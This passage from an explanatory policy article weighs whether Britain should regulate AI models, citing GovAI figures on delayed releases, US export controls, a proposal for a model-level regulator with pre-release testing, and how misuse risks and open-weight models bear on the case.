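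The detail is less helpful to him. The law in question was mostly data protection, which Britain already has, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. About 15% of Meta's releases were late or missing in Britain, compared with 7% overall. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, but only for the chatbot, since developers could use the model through their own software from the start. In the first five months of 2026, neither market missed any public release.

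GovAI's figures stop before August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. A new count starting then would be the fairest test of Reynolds's claim, because the EU now has much of the regulation he says Britain cannot risk.

In June 2026, Britain lost access to a leading model without having passed any AI law, because American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation. Washington can also punish a country for unrelated rules. In December 2025, it paused a technology agreement with Britain amid disputes over food standards and a digital services tax. Avoiding AI regulation therefore does not guarantee access, although a British AI law could give Washington another grievance.

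oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes the fullest case for acting first. The essay, by a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, proposes a regulator that would enforce the promises companies made at Seoul, including testing before release. It would be more efficient, the essay argues, to ask a few developers once to make their models resistant to misuse than to ask thousands of businesses that use them and cannot change them. A regulator need not block models automatically, and having the power to do so would give Britain something to bargain with.

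The essay recommends keeping the regulator separate from AISI and strictly limiting what information passes between them, as already happens in finance. It adds that voluntary cooperation may fail even then, because if a company releases a model after AISI warns it of a danger, the warning could be used against it in a negligence claim. As models get riskier, companies may prefer not to be told. This concern is sound and applies whether or not Parliament legislates.

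The essay also separates harms that a British law could stop from those it could not. If a chatbot too easily starts sexual conversations with children, Britain can keep it off the market whatever America thinks. If a foreign model helps somebody make a virus, a British ban on the model will not keep the virus out. Some people conclude that Britain should at least have the same model, to help find a cure. oliritchie replies that making a virus is much easier than stopping one, so access might not help much and could also give the tool to British criminals. This argument works better for biology than for computer security, where defenders can use the same tool to find and fix flaws.

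Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill suggests that ministers partly agree. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government said its October amendment would help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and consultation would follow. Reynolds is also wrong that there would be nobody to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and both OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers there.

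The severity of the access problem depends on what the law requires. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents and publish safety information, so matching British duties would cost developers little, and they seem very unlikely to give up British customers to avoid them. If Britain could veto a release, however, a company could launch everywhere else and leave Britain waiting, and ministers would come under pressure to approve the model quickly. The committee estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. Most of that would come from widespread use by ordinary businesses. A few weeks' delay to the newest model would hardly affect that use, but losing access altogether would.

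Reynolds is more convincing when he says that a British law would not remove the risks. It could protect people in Britain only from models whose developers want to sell there. The same objection applies to waiting for the Manchester Compact. The summit is eleven months away, and if open-weight models stay three to seven months behind the best commercial ones, by then anybody will be able to download a model about as capable as the best on sale today.
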